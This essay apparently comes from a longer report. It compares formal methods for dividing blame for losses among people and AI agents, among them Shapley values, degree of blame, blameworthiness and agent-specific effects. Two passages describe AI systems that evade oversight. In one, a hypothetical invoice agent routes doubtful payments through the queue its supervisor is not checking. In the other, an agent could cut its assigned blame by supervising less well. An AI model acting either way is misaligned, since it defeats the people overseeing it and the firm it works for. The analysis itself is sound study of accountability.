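### Objections to the axioms and the averaging

The best-known critique of Shapley values is *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020). It concerns their use in explaining a machine learning model's prediction by dividing it among the model's inputs. Several of its objections also apply to dividing losses.

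One problem is that adding a redundant input changes the other inputs' shares, even if the model's predictions stay the same. This is the many-copies problem, in which the configurer's share rises from a half to two thirds when the company adds a second copy. Kumar and colleagues discuss a reply by Frye and colleagues, who average only over orders that put causes before their effects. Under their method, a duplicate input known to be an effect of the original gets nothing, and the other shares don't change. But Kumar and colleagues object that the results then depend heavily on how much the modeller knows about the causes.

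Restricting the orders would be a bad way to divide the invoice loss. If the investigator used only the order in which the parties acted, the supervisor, who acted last, would bear the entire £900 in the basic case. In the many-copies case, the first copy to submit would bear the entire loss, so the AI side's share with 700 copies would rise from 0.14% to 100%.

Kumar and colleagues also question additivity, which they say game theorists have called "mathematically convenient". Dropping additivity allows other rules, such as dividing the loss equally among everyone who is not a null player. With 700 copies, that rule gives the AI side 99.86% and the configurer 0.14%, exactly the reverse of the Shapley result.

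Additivity is easier to defend for money than for a model's inputs. Suppose the configurer and one agent together lose £900 on one invoice, and the configurer and a second agent lose £900 on another. If a court split each loss equally between the two parties involved, the configurer would owe £450 per invoice, or £900 in total. If it instead combined the losses and split the £1,800 equally among all three, the configurer would owe only £600. Additivity rules out this difference, which seems right.

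A further objection is that when every factor is necessary, the Shapley value divides the result equally, however much the factors differ in size. Kumar and colleagues show this for a model that multiplies its inputs together. Token approvers raise the same problem, because a required sign-off gets the same share as any other necessary factor. Grouping factors into blocks or weighting them doesn't solve this without a judgement from outside the causal model.

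*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that an irrelevant input can get a larger Shapley value than a relevant one. This should worry people who use the values to explain predictions, but it can't happen in the invoice cases as set up here. In those cases, adding a party to a group never prevents a loss, so a party that belongs to no minimal loss-causing group is a null player and gets a Shapley value of zero.

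The philosopher David Cooper, as Friedenberg and Halpern report, objects to efficiency itself. The flavour of a good stew comes from how its ingredients combine, and no ingredient is responsible for a definite portion of it. Similarly, a group may be to blame for something without its blame dividing among the members. Cooper may well be right about the basic case. An insurer's need to collect £900 is still a reason to agree on a division, but it doesn't show that the division measures anything.

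Efficiency also conflicts with rewarding good performance. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) proves that no method can satisfy efficiency, symmetry and the null-player condition while also guaranteeing that an agent never gets more blame for performing better. The paper tests this in a simulation in which one agent crosses a grid where some squares carry penalties, and a second agent can override it but incurs a penalty for doing so. The second agent relies on a model of the first agent's behavior and performs best when that model is correct. Under the Shapley value, however, it did not get the least blame when its model was correct. An agent in a supervisor's position could therefore reduce its blame by supervising less well.

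Their alternative, *average participation*, gives up efficiency. For each group, it divides the part of the loss that the group could have prevented equally among the members who can make a difference in at least one group. It then averages each person's or system's share over all groups. In the two-approver case, only the agent and clerk together could have prevented the £900 loss, so each has a share of £450 in one of the three possible groups and nothing in the other two. Each therefore owes £150, which leaves £600 unassigned. The method gives better incentives in their simulation, but an insurer would still have to decide who pays the £600.

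The Shapley value does better in *Causation and the Incentives of Multiple Injurers* (2021), which finds that both it and the NESS test give injurers the best incentives to take care when they act simultaneously, but gives reasons to prefer the Shapley value. This finding is useful for two approvers who sign independently, but a supervisor usually acts after the agent and can see what it did.

### People and AI in the same calculation

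Some recent work uses Shapley values to divide credit among AI agents, a setting in which a researcher can run each group of agents and measure the result. In *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), three agents solve separate parts of a medical task, and a group's value is its score on a marking scheme. The paper uses the classical Shapley value as the benchmark for a new method that uses only what happened in the actual run.

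A supervisor is harder to include because the same person can't review the same invoice for the first time twice, once with the agent's recommendation and once without. The agent may also have influenced the supervisor's decision, for example by displaying "details verified". *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026) argues that such indirect effects make it hard to distinguish human and AI contributions by looking only at the output. It adds that even a good record of who influenced what can't determine who is responsible for the harm.

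*Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (Qi, Schölkopf and Jin, 2024) rejects the Shapley value for dividing responsibility between people and AI, because parties that contribute more to a task may get more blame. The concern makes sense for an AI agent that handles nearly all of a company's invoices. It will be involved in nearly all of the losses, even if it makes fewer mistakes per invoice than a person would.

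Qi and colleagues propose a rule for systems in which an AI decides the cases it is confident about and flags the rest for a person. If a person deciding alone would have avoided the error, the AI and whoever designed the flagging are responsible. If a person would have made the same error, the person is responsible if the AI flagged the case; otherwise, the AI and the designer are. An agent that pays a perfect forgery without flagging it is therefore responsible, even though flagging would have changed nothing. Qi and colleagues accept this because they judge the AI by what it should have considered. The rule is easy to apply, but it does not determine how the responsible parties should divide the loss.

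An AI can't pay damages, so any share of fault assigned to it has to go to someone who can. Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 Americans to act as jurors and divide fault for AI-related harms among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, its user and the AI itself. About 36% blamed the AI. They then had to divide the fault again without it. Participants moved some of the AI's share to the victim or the user in 27% to 73% of the cases where they had blamed the AI, depending on how the researchers counted.

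The Shapley value allows the same shift. If the investigator removes the agent from the basic case and treats its submission as a background condition, the configurer and supervisor owe £450 each, so the supervisor takes on half of the agent's £300. If the investigator keeps the agent in the calculation and bills its share to the configurer, the configurer owes £600 and the supervisor £300. Both divisions satisfy the axioms for the parties they include, so the investigator needs a rule about who answers for the agent to choose between them.

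## Adjusting for what each party knew and could have done

The measures so far take no account of what the parties knew. Suppose the bank had warned one supervisor about forged invoices, while another had no reason to suspect anything. If each lets the same forgery through, each gets the same degree of responsibility and the same share of the £900, though most people would blame the warned supervisor far more. Chockler and Halpern discuss a child who pokes at a gun's trigger out of curiosity and kills his father. The child's degree of responsibility is 1, but he is hardly to blame if he had no idea that anyone might die.

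### The degree of blame

Chockler and Halpern's *degree of blame* is the degree of responsibility that an agent could have expected its act to have. The investigator lists the situations the agent considered possible before acting and gives each a probability. (The list and its probabilities together make up the agent's *epistemic state*.) Then

degree of blame = sum over situations of [probability of the situation × degree of responsibility in it]

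In their example, ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner, who dies. One rifle holds live bullets and the other nine hold blanks, and no marksman knows which he has. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10. If the marksman with the live bullets were instead certain that he had blanks, his degree of responsibility would still be 1, but his degree of blame would be 0.

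Now take a supervisor who approves an invoice without reading it. She believes that unread invoices cause a loss 2% of the time and read ones 0.5%. Assuming that reading an invoice never causes a loss, she faces three possibilities:

- In 98% of cases there is no loss, so her degree of responsibility is 0.
- In 0.5% of cases the forgery would fool a careful reader, so not reading it makes no difference and her degree is again 0.
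- In 1.5% of cases reading would prevent the loss, so her degree is 1.

Her degree of blame is therefore 0.015. If this invoice turns out to be a forgery that reading it would have exposed, her degree of responsibility for the loss is 1.

### Whose knowledge, and when

The supervisor's actual beliefs may be the wrong ones to use when assessing blame. Chockler and Halpern describe a doctor whose patient dies from a drug that is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. The doctor didn't know about the danger, so his degree of blame is 0 given his actual beliefs. A lawyer might argue that he should have known, because the medical literature documents the danger, and should have checked the patient's blood pressure. His degree of blame is high given the beliefs he would then have had. An investigator could also use what the doctor believes after the death, when he will think it much more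 likely that the drug was the cause. Different legal theories have treated each of these three sets of beliefs as relevant.

For the supervisor, suppose that the bank had sent a warning she never opened, and that anyone who read it would have put the two risks at 20% and 5%:

| Beliefs used | Chance of loss if unread | Chance of loss if read | Degree of blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| What she believed before acting | 2% | 0.5% | 0.015 |
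| What she should have believed | 20% | 5% | 0.15 |
| Her own beliefs, updated after the loss | 100% | 25% | 0.75 |

The last row follows from the first. Once we know the money was lost, we can exclude the 98% of cases without a loss. Reading would have prevented the loss in three quarters of the remaining 2%.

Chockler and Halpern make the same calculation for Joe, who sprays insecticide on his cornfield, which raises his neighbour Glenn's chance of catching a cold from 20% to 30%. A cold costs Glenn $300. Before anyone falls ill, the spraying costs Glenn $30 on average. After Glenn catches a cold, there is a one-in-three chance that he would not have caught it without the spraying, so the expected damage is $100.

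These amounts are more consistent than they look. If Joe pays $100 whenever a neighbour catches a cold, he pays $30 per neighbour on average, because 30% of them catch one. Similarly, the supervisor pays the same on average whether she is charged £675 (0.75 × £900) for each loss on an unread invoice or £13.50 for every invoice she doesn't read. An insurer who only hears about losses can reasonably use the £675 figure, but it would be an unfair measure of her fault, because it is based on information she couldn't have had.

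Work on AI liability also distinguishes between actual and expected knowledge. *Toward a Unified Security Framework for AI Agents* (2025) contrasts a model based on intention, under which a party is liable only if it actually knew the facts, with one based on negligence, under which a party must understand and avoid reasonably foreseeable consequences. Under the negligence model, failing to open the bank's warning would not excuse a party.

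### Discounting for the cost of acting otherwise

In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) calculate blameworthiness by comparing the probability of the outcome under different actions, without using degrees of responsibility. They also consider what the agent would have had to sacrifice to act differently. If Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life, few people would blame him for doing nothing, even though his choice determined whether Tom died.

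Their degree of *blameworthiness*, relative to one alternative, is

blameworthiness = (rise in the probability of the outcome) × (N − extra cost of the alternative) / N

A negative rise or a negative extra cost counts as 0. N is larger than the cost of any available action, and a larger N makes cost less of an excuse. With several alternatives, the investigator uses the one that gives the highest result.

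The supervisor's blameworthiness before the discount is 0.02 − 0.005 = 0.015, the same as her degree of blame. If reading an invoice takes £5 worth of her time, the discount reduces her blameworthiness to 0.01425 when N = £100 and to 0.0075 when N = £10. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that the choice of N is somewhat subjective and depends on the situation.

The formula does not include the size of the loss. Reading a £900 invoice saves £13.50 on average, which justifies spending £5 of the supervisor's time, but reading a £90 invoice saves only £1.35. She has a much better excuse for skipping the £90 invoice, but her blameworthiness under the formula is the same for both unless someone lowers N for small invoices.

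The result depends even more on whether the investigator judges one act or a policy. Suppose the supervisor leaves 100 invoices unread and the risks are independent. The chance of at least one loss is then 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. If she had read them all, it would have been 1 − 0.995^100, or about 39%. Her blameworthiness for at least one loss occurring is 0.47 before the discount, about thirty times the number for a single invoice. Skipping any one invoice adds little risk, so judging each separately would assign little blame for it, even to a supervisor who never reads any.

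Blameworthiness comes closer to measuring control than the degree of responsibility does, because it covers all the circumstances the agent thought possible, not just the one that occurred. But it measures the control the agent believed, or should have believed, it had. If a supervisor wrongly thinks she can never detect a forgery by reading, her blameworthiness is 0 when calculated from her own beliefs, no matter how many forgeries she could have stopped.

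Blameworthiness also doesn't depend on what happens next. The supervisor's would still be 0.015 if the invoice she didn't read had been genuine. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore treat blameworthiness as one component of moral responsibility, alongside causation and intention.

### When everyone expects the outcome anyway

Comparing probabilities gives a strange result when several people could each bring about the same harm. Friedenberg and Halpern describe 100 fishermen on a lake where the fish will die out if at least ten fishermen overfish. Each fisherman correctly expects that many others will overfish, so he thinks his own catch will make almost no difference. His blameworthiness is therefore close to 0, even though the fishermen together have wiped out the fish.

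They solve this by asking what the group could have done by coordinating, and how hard coordinating would have been. The formula is the same, except that it compares the probability of the outcome as things stood with its probability after a feasible attempt at coordination. The group's blameworthiness is low if the fishermen share no language, which makes coordination very hard, and high if they could easily have agreed to fine anyone who overfished. The Shapley value then divides the group's blameworthiness among its members.

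In the two-approver case, we judge the agent and the clerk by the beliefs of someone who knew that the invoice was a forgery and that both would sign. Neither could have prevented the loss alone. If they could have consulted each other for £10 and N is £100, their joint blameworthiness is 1 × 90/100 = 0.9, or 0.45 each. If they could have done so only after the configurer connected them, for the same total cost, preventing the loss required all three, and each gets 0.3. The method can therefore assign blame to a configurer who designed a system in which nobody could warn anybody else.

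Friedenberg and Halpern also give the example of a committee of seven that fails to pass a good bill, which needed four yes votes and got two. One of the five who voted no believed that each of the other six had a 60% chance of voting yes, that members could raise everyone's chances by lobbying together, and that changing her own vote would cost her 2,000 units. The group's blameworthiness is about 0.390 and hers is about 0.073. If changing her vote had cost only 500 units, hers would have been 0.120. If she had thought lobbying less effective, the group's blameworthiness would have fallen to 0.317, but hers would have risen slightly, to 0.079, because her own vote would have mattered more. Even a member who voted yes has a blameworthiness of 0.022, since she could have lobbied the others.

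All of these numbers depend on one person's beliefs. A group has no single set of beliefs, so the investigator has to use one member's beliefs or those that society would expect of a reasonable member. If the group includes both an agent and a clerk, the parties could easily disagree about whose beliefs to use.

### Beckers's combined measure

Beckers keeps the focus on individuals, but considers two probabilities: that the outcome happens, and that the agent causes it. In his bombing example, a bomb has two switches and three detonators:

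- Detonator 1 works if only switch 1 is on.
- Detonator 2 works if only switch 2 is on.
- Detonator 3 works whenever switch 1 is on.

An assassin controls switch 2 and thinks there is a 60% chance that his colleague will turn on switch 1. He turns on switch 2, his colleague does nothing, and the bomb explodes.

The assassin raised the probability of an explosion from 0.6 to 1 by turning on switch 2, but he lowered the probability that he would cause it from 0.6 to 0.4. With switch 2 on, he causes the explosion only if switch 1 is off (probability 0.4). With switch 2 off, he causes it if switch 1 is on (probability 0.6), because detonator 1 can then go off alongside detonator 3. Braham and van Hees hold agents responsible only if they failed to minimise the probability of causing the outcome, so their condition would excuse him. Beckers concludes that the probability of the outcome should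 take priority over the probability of causing it.

He does not drop the probability of causing it, because of cases like a firing squad. If every member is certain that the others will shoot, none of them changes the probability of the death, and a test based only on that probability would hold nobody responsible. On his definition, an agent that caused the outcome (by the CNESS test) is responsible if some alternative action, by the agent's own beliefs, would have

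- made the outcome less likely, or
- left the outcome equally likely but made the agent less likely to cause it.

For the degree, the investigator compares the act with the alternative that makes the outcome least likely. If several do so equally, the comparison is with the one least likely to cause it:

degree = (rise in the probability of the outcome) + α × (rise in the probability of causing it)

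Here α is a weight that someone has to choose, and a fall in the probability of causing the outcome counts as 0. The bomber's degree is 0.4 for any α.

The measures disagree most about a crooked clerk in the two-approver case who knows that the invoice is a forgery and signs it anyway. The table uses α = 0.5 and leaves out the discount for cost:

| Party | Degree of responsibility | Degree of blame | Blameworthiness | Beckers's degree |
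|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor who didn't read the invoice | 1 | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.0225 |
| Crooked clerk, certain that the agent will sign | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Crooked clerk who thinks it 90% likely that the agent will sign | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

A blameworthiness of 0 for a crook looks like a serious mistake, but Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner defend a similar result. If an army is certain to install Smith as the winner of an election whatever the vote, they hold that someone who votes for Smith bears no blame for that outcome. They add that such certainty is rarely reasonable. That is true of armies but less true of software, since a clerk may have watched the agent approve a thousand invoices without refusing one. Beckers's verdict on the clerk seems better, but under his second condition people are at fault for taking part in a harm they could not have prevented, so his measure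 depends even less on control. The degree he defines can also exceed 1, which makes it even less suitable as a share.

### What can stand for an AI's beliefs

All these measures need probabilities from the agent. An investigator can ask an AI component how confident it is, but its answer may be a poor guide to how often it is right. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had coding agents attempt 100 software tasks and then asked agents built on the same models whether the solutions worked. The average stated chance of success was 73% for GPT-5.2 Codex, which succeeded 35% of the time, and 77% for Gemini 3 Pro, which succeeded 22% of the time.

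The wording of the prompt affected the estimates too. A reviewing agent gave one faulty solution an 85% chance of success when asked to assess it, and 25% when told to look for problems. If those numbers represent the AI's beliefs, its blameworthiness depends on how someone chose to word the prompt. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) suggests that a model's stated confidence may also reflect how firmly it holds to an answer more than whether the answer is right.

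Newer models do not judge their own chances of success better on every task. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra chose 100 open mathematical conjectures it thought it had at least an even chance of settling. It estimated its chance at 62% on average but settled about 10%. Yet in *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence was within 0.1 percentage points of its accuracy. Some models are instead underconfident. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 named a text's author correctly 27% of the time with an average confidence of 17.5%. On the same test, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was overconfident, with 5% accuracy and an average confidence of 43%. An investigator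 therefore needs to know how closely the model's confidence matches its accuracy on the task in question, rather than in general.

Taking stated confidence at face value would also reward overconfidence. If an invoice agent reports 99% confidence that an invoice is genuine, the implied risk of loss from submitting it is at most 1%, so the agent's blameworthiness is at most 0.01. A more cautious agent that reports 90% and submits the same invoice could get 0.1. The overconfident agent resembles the drunk driver who sincerely believes he is safe to drive, whom Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would judge by the beliefs he ought to have had.

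One repair is to correct the agent's stated probability using past results. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) groups a model's outputs by stated confidence and has people check a sample from each group. If 6% of the invoices that the agent rated 99% safe turn out to be forgeries, the investigator can use a risk of 6% instead of 1%. The corrected probabilities are *calibrated*, meaning that they match how often things happen. But calibration is not enough, because, as *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out, a system that always reports the average rate is perfectly calibrated yet does not distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. If 2% of invoices are forgeries and an agent reports a 2% risk for every invoice, then, judged by that number, it would be no more blameworthy for submitting an obvious forgery than for submitting a flawless one.

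The remaining option is a required standard, which specifies what a system in this role should have worked out from the information it had. For example, an invoice agent should compare the bank details on an invoice with the company's records. If 30% of invoices with changed details are forgeries, the agent should have put the risk at 30%, whatever it reported. This seems the best choice for the AI component, provided that the parties agree on the standard before a loss, as they should with the measure itself.

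The agent's stated confidence still matters for judging the people. A configurer who knew about the 6% error rate and let the agent pay anything it called 99% safe can't claim ignorance. A supervisor who saw "99% genuine" on the screen had some reason not to read the invoice, unless someone had told her the number was unreliable.

### Errors that a human would have made too

Qi and colleagues' rule for AI systems that flag uncertain cases for a person sets a required standard of this kind. They tested it on pneumonia diagnosis from chest X-rays, using a simple image model as the AI and a stronger one, ResNet-18, in place of the human. This let them see what the "human" would have decided in every case, including those the AI never flagged.

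Compared with the stronger model working alone, the combined system's F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, fell from 0.896 to 0.831. The combined system made 158 errors:

| Type of error | Number | Whom the rule charges |
|---|---|---|
| The human would have avoided it | 73 | the AI and the designer of the flagging mechanism |
| The human would have made it too; not flagged | 83 | the AI and the designer of the flagging mechanism |
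| The human would have made it too; flagged | 2 | the human |

The 83 are the difficult cases, because flagging them would have changed nothing. Qi and colleagues still hold the AI responsible, arguing that a responsible AI would always consider that asking a human might help.

This argument has some merit. When the AI decided a case alone, it could not tell whether the human would have done better. Of its 156 unflagged errors, the human would have been right in 73 (47%) and wrong in the other 83. Judged by what the AI could have known beforehand, not flagging one of the 83 may have been just as careless as not flagging one of the 73. But the argument supports blaming the AI for how it decides when to ask, rather than for the individual errors, because it applies equally to cases that the AI decided carelessly and happened to get right, where nobody charges it with an error.

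*Duty to Warn in Strategic Games* (Naumov and Tao, 2019) instead proposes a formal test under which a party that gave no warning is to blame for an outcome if it knew how another party could have prevented it. The paper's example is the killing of Tatiana Tarasoff in California in 1969. Her parents could have taken her away on holiday, but they did not know when an attack was likely. The killer had told a university psychologist about his plan, so the university knew what her parents could have done.

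The pneumonia AI did not know that a human review would prevent any particular error, so on this test it is not to blame for failing to flag any of the 156. The court in the Tarasoff case also included dangers that a therapist should have recognised by the standards of the profession. A similar extension could make the AI responsible for some of the 73, if there were signs that the human was good at reading such images. It could not make the AI responsible for the other 83, because no review by this human would have prevented them.

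A better argument for attributing the 83 errors to the AI is that it gave the wrong diagnosis, and a correct one would have prevented each error. The rule already applies this comparison to the human for the 2 flagged errors. But the argument doesn't extend to the designer of the flagging mechanism, whose work affected only which cases reached the human.

Charging the designer for the 83 also creates a bad incentive, because the designer could shift the charge to the human by flagging all of them, even if that helped no patients. Charging the designer only for the 73 would reward flagging only where it helps.

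Nobody could sort the errors this precisely with a real radiologist. Two image models may also share more mistakes than a model and a person would, which would make the 83 too large. A hospital could instead have radiologists independently read a sample of the unflagged X-rays. If they would have corrected 47% of the AI's errors, the designer's degree of blame for each unflagged error, judged after the event, would be 0.47. The total over 156 errors would be 73, the number that better flagging would have prevented.

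## Dividing responsibility over a long run of AI and human actions

The pneumonia system made one decision per X-ray. Many AI agents instead work in long runs, in which the agent and a person respond to each other's actions over dozens of steps. If one action had been different, the other party would often have acted differently afterwards. An investigator has to decide whether to attribute those later actions to the party that took them or the party that prompted them.

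Researchers usually describe such a run as a *multi-agent decision process*. At each step the world is in some state, such as a patient's condition or the contents of a payment queue. Each party sees all or part of that state and chooses an action according to its *policy*, a rule that sets the probability of each action given what the party knows. The state and the actions determine the probability of each possible next state.

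An investigator can't work out from probabilities alone what would have happened on one occasion. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* therefore turns the process into a causal model by splitting each uncertain choice into a fixed equation and a hidden random number. For example, if a supervisor stops 40% of forged invoices, the model includes a random number between 0 and 1 for each forged invoice, and she stops the invoice if the number is below 0.4. When the investigator changes one action in the model, every random number stays the same, so the other parties' later actions change only if they respond to that change.

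### When the other party would have reacted

The paper shows that Halpern's modified definition can misidentify causes when parties react to each other. A bodyguard expects someone to poison a diner and puts an antidote in the diner's water. The assassin sees this and poisons the wine, and the diner dies. If the bodyguard had protected the wine, the assassin would have poisoned the water. The modified definition still counts the bodyguard's choice as a cause of the death, because it lets the investigator hold the assassin's choice of the wine fixed while moving the antidote to the wine, which would save the diner.

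An AI agent could put a supervisor in the same position. Suppose a company has two payment queues and the supervisor has time to check only one. An agent trained to get invoices paid quickly sends doubtful ones through the other, and the company loses money. If the investigator holds the agent's choice fixed, the supervisor's choice of queue is a cause of the loss. If the investigator instead assumes the agent would have switched queues in response to the supervisor, the company would have lost the money whichever queue the supervisor checked.

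Ranking situations by normality doesn't help. The assassin was trying to keep the poison away from the antidote, so a world in which both end up in the same drink is less normal than what happened. Excluding that world clears the bodyguard, but it also clears the assassin, so the death is left without a cause.

The paper adds two requirements:

- *Minimality:* the cause and the frozen actions together must contain nothing unnecessary. The bodyguard's choice fails, because the test has to freeze the assassin's action, which is already a cause by itself.
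- *Same information:* an action can be part of a cause only if the party taking it would have known the same things in the imagined run as in the actual one.

The second requirement matters for agents that retry. Suppose an agent pays a forged invoice on Monday and would have tried again on Tuesday if Monday's payment had failed. The money would have been saved only if the agent had not submitted the payment on either day. The but-for test therefore gives a strange joint cause, which is that the agent submitted on Monday and did not submit on Tuesday. The agent's only reason for not submitting on Tuesday was that it had already paid. The same-information requirement makes the lack of a Tuesday submission a background assumption and leaves Monday's submission as the cause.

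To see how much this matters, the researchers simulated the whole team card game 250 times, with hands of four to eight cards. In the games with six-card hands, the two agents took 12 actions between them. In at least half of those games, the modified definition listed two or more actions as parts of causes that failed the same-information requirement, and the but-for test listed three or more. Correcting for violations of the requirements also changed the two agents' degrees of responsibility. The largest combined change in any game was between 50% and 112%, depending on the measure, out of a possible 200% (100% for each agent). For Chockler and Halpern's measure, enforcing minimality changed the degrees in only one of the 250 games.

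The same-information requirement also has an awkward result. In the parts order example with the fallback program, the AI's bad draft and the operator's decision to discard it passed the but-for test only together, because the money is safe if the operator sends an empty list. But the operator would then have been looking at a different draft. Under the requirement, the operator's choice therefore becomes a background assumption, and the discarded draft becomes a cause by itself. Supervisors nearly always act on information from the AI component, so applying the requirement could often excuse them. An investigator who uses it should report the background assumptions alongside the causes.

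### Effects that run through the other party

Even when an action clearly made a difference, it may have done so only by changing what someone else did. *Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) studies this with a simulation of treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In each round, an AI recommends a treatment and a supervising clinician can override it. Suppose the AI recommended treatment C and the patient died, but would have lived if the AI had recommended E. This does not show that E was the better treatment, because the clinician might have distrusted E and given something else that worked.

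To measure how much of the effect runs through the clinician, they compare three imagined worlds:

- *The alternative run:* the AI recommends E, and everyone responds as they naturally would.
- *The actual run:* the AI recommends C.
- *The mixed run:* the AI recommends C, and its later recommendations stay as they actually were, but the clinician does whatever the clinician would have done in the alternative run.

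The *clinician-specific effect* is the probability of survival in the mixed run minus the probability of survival in the actual run. The latter probability is 0 because the patient died.

The same calculation works for the invoice agent. Suppose the supervisor stops every invoice that carries a warning, and the agent submitted the forgery without one. In the mixed run, the agent still gives no warning, but the supervisor stops the invoice as if it had. The money is safe, so the whole effect of a warning runs through the supervisor. Now suppose the agent could instead have replaced the forged bank details with the supplier's real ones. The supervisor would have approved the invoice either way, so in the mixed run the money still goes to the fraudster. The correction would have saved the same money as the warning, but none of its effect runs through the supervisor.

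Older methods compare only two worlds and cut some of the arrows in the causal model to isolate a path. Triantafyllou and colleagues show why this fails over several rounds. For example, a clinician might ignore the AI's recommendations and decide whether to override by looking only at the patient. A different early treatment could change the patient's condition and therefore the clinician's later decisions. Cutting the arrow from the early treatment to the patient removes this effect, but if the arrow is kept, the method can report an effect through a clinician who never overrides anything.

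In the simulation, effects through the other party were often large. In failed treatments, the researchers identified 9,197 alternative actions that would have raised the chance of success by at least 80 percentage points. When they set the clinician's trust in the AI at 0.6, close to 40% of the AI's alternative actions had a clinician-specific effect above 0.75. But the "clinician" was a policy the researchers had computed for the simulator, so the figure is weak evidence of how real clinicians respond.

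### Splitting the effect of one override

A later paper, *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024), splits an action's total effect into parts. It describes a simulated patient whose treatment failed after the clinician followed the AI's recommendation of mechanical ventilation at step 10. If the clinician had overridden the AI and given vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, the treatment would have had an 82% chance of success.

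Their formula amounts to changing the run in two stages:

| What the investigator changes | Chance of success | Part of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | none |
| Only the later choices of the AI and the clinician, as if the override had happened | 0.374 | 45.6% |
| The override as well, with its effects on the patient | 0.820 | 54.4% |

Changing the treatment first and the later choices second could give a different split. In another of their simulations, where software agents deliver objects, the two parts did not add up to the whole when each was measured on its own against the actual run.

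They then use the Shapley value to divide the 45.6% between the AI's later responses and the clinician's, and the AI's share is larger. They suggest that the clinician might bear 73.5% of the blame for not overriding. This assumes that a clinician should be able to predict how a treatment affects the patient but not how the AI will respond, especially after a change of model. The AI's later responses must therefore account for the remaining 26.5%, and the clinician's later responses for 45.6 − 26.5 = 19.1%.

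The 26.5% is a discount on the clinician's responsibility, and the example doesn't assign it to anyone else. It shouldn't be assigned to the AI. The AI's later responses are part of the reason the override would have worked, so they don't show that the AI did anything wrong. If anyone should bear the 26.5%, the best candidate may be whoever changed the model without telling the clinician how the new one behaves. The discount also assumes that the clinician could foresee nothing about the AI's responses. A clinician who had worked with an earlier version would probably have expected some of them.

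The split also depends on how much the clinician trusts the AI. Triantafyllou and colleagues examined 8,728 alternative actions from 600 failed treatments. As they raised the trust setting, the part of the effect that ran through the clinician's later responses fell, reaching zero at complete trust. This almost follows from the set-up, because a clinician who never overrides the AI does the same thing in every imagined run. Such a clinician could still have overridden the AI, however. The number measures how much the clinician's behaviour would have varied, not how much control the clinician had. An investigator who read it as a measure of control would wrongly conclude that a supervisor who approves everything has no control.

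Measuring each party's responses separately doesn't give a usable split either. Suppose the patient would have recovered only if the AI had later recommended a certain drug and the clinician had accepted it. Changing either party's response alone has an effect of 0, but changing both has an effect of 1. In the sepsis simulations, the sum of the two separate effects differed from their joint effect by up to 95%, counting only the part of the action's effect that runs through later responses. Shapley values always add up to the joint effect, and here they would give each party half.

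### What the records leave open

All these numbers depend on the hidden random numbers, which no record contains. Suppose a company's records show that a supervisor stops 40% of forged invoices when there is no warning and 70% when there is one. She has just let one through without a warning. Would a warning have made her stop it? At least three models fit the records perfectly:

- The warning only ever helps. Of every 100 forgeries, she would stop the same 40 as before and another 30 of the 60 she would have missed. This invoice is one of the 60, so the chance is 30/60, or 50%.
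- What she does with a warning is unrelated to what she does without one. The chance is 70%.
- The warning makes her catch all 60 that she would have missed, but distracts her from 30 of the 40 she would have caught. The chance is 100%.

Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that agent-specific effects generally can't be worked out from records, however many there are, and add that experimental data wouldn't change this. They then give two assumptions that together make it possible to work out these effects.

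One assumption is that the hidden random numbers are independent of each other. This fails if a supervisor misses several forgeries in a row because she is tired, unless the model has a variable for tiredness. The other assumption, *noise monotonicity*, is that the possible values of each variable have a known order and that a higher random number never produces a lower value, whatever the circumstances. In the warning example, this assumption selects the model in which a warning can only help, which gives an answer of 50%.

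"Stop" and "approve" are easy to put in order, but eight sepsis treatments have no obvious order. In a simulation of six agents moving through a network, assuming the wrong order could produce large errors, although reversing the correct order had relatively little effect. Small errors about the agents' policies mattered less. The researchers also prove that a model with noise monotonicity can reproduce the probabilities of any process of this kind, so the records can never show that the assumption of noise monotonicity is false.

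Their later paper acknowledges that assumptions like these are "often violated in practice" and suggests calculating bounds instead of a single number. For the supervisor, the bounds are 50% and 100%. A range is less convenient for dividing £900, but it shows the parties how much the answer depends on the model. An investigator who reports only the 50% has chosen, without saying so, the figure that gives the least weight to the agent's missing warning.

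### Rerunning the AI component

AI agents allow a kind of evidence that people don't. An investigator can restore the files and messages as they stood at any step and let the agent continue from there many times. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, did this with coding agents. For each step they estimated V, the probability that the agent would still succeed if it carried on from that point. The step's share of the responsibility is then

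share = (V before the step − V after the step) / V at the start

Suppose V, the agent's chance of success, starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.4, then 0.1, then 0. Dividing each drop by the starting value of 0.5 gives the three steps shares of 20%, 60% and 20%. The shares in a failed run always add up to 100% because V ends at 0. A step that improves the agent's chances has a negative share.

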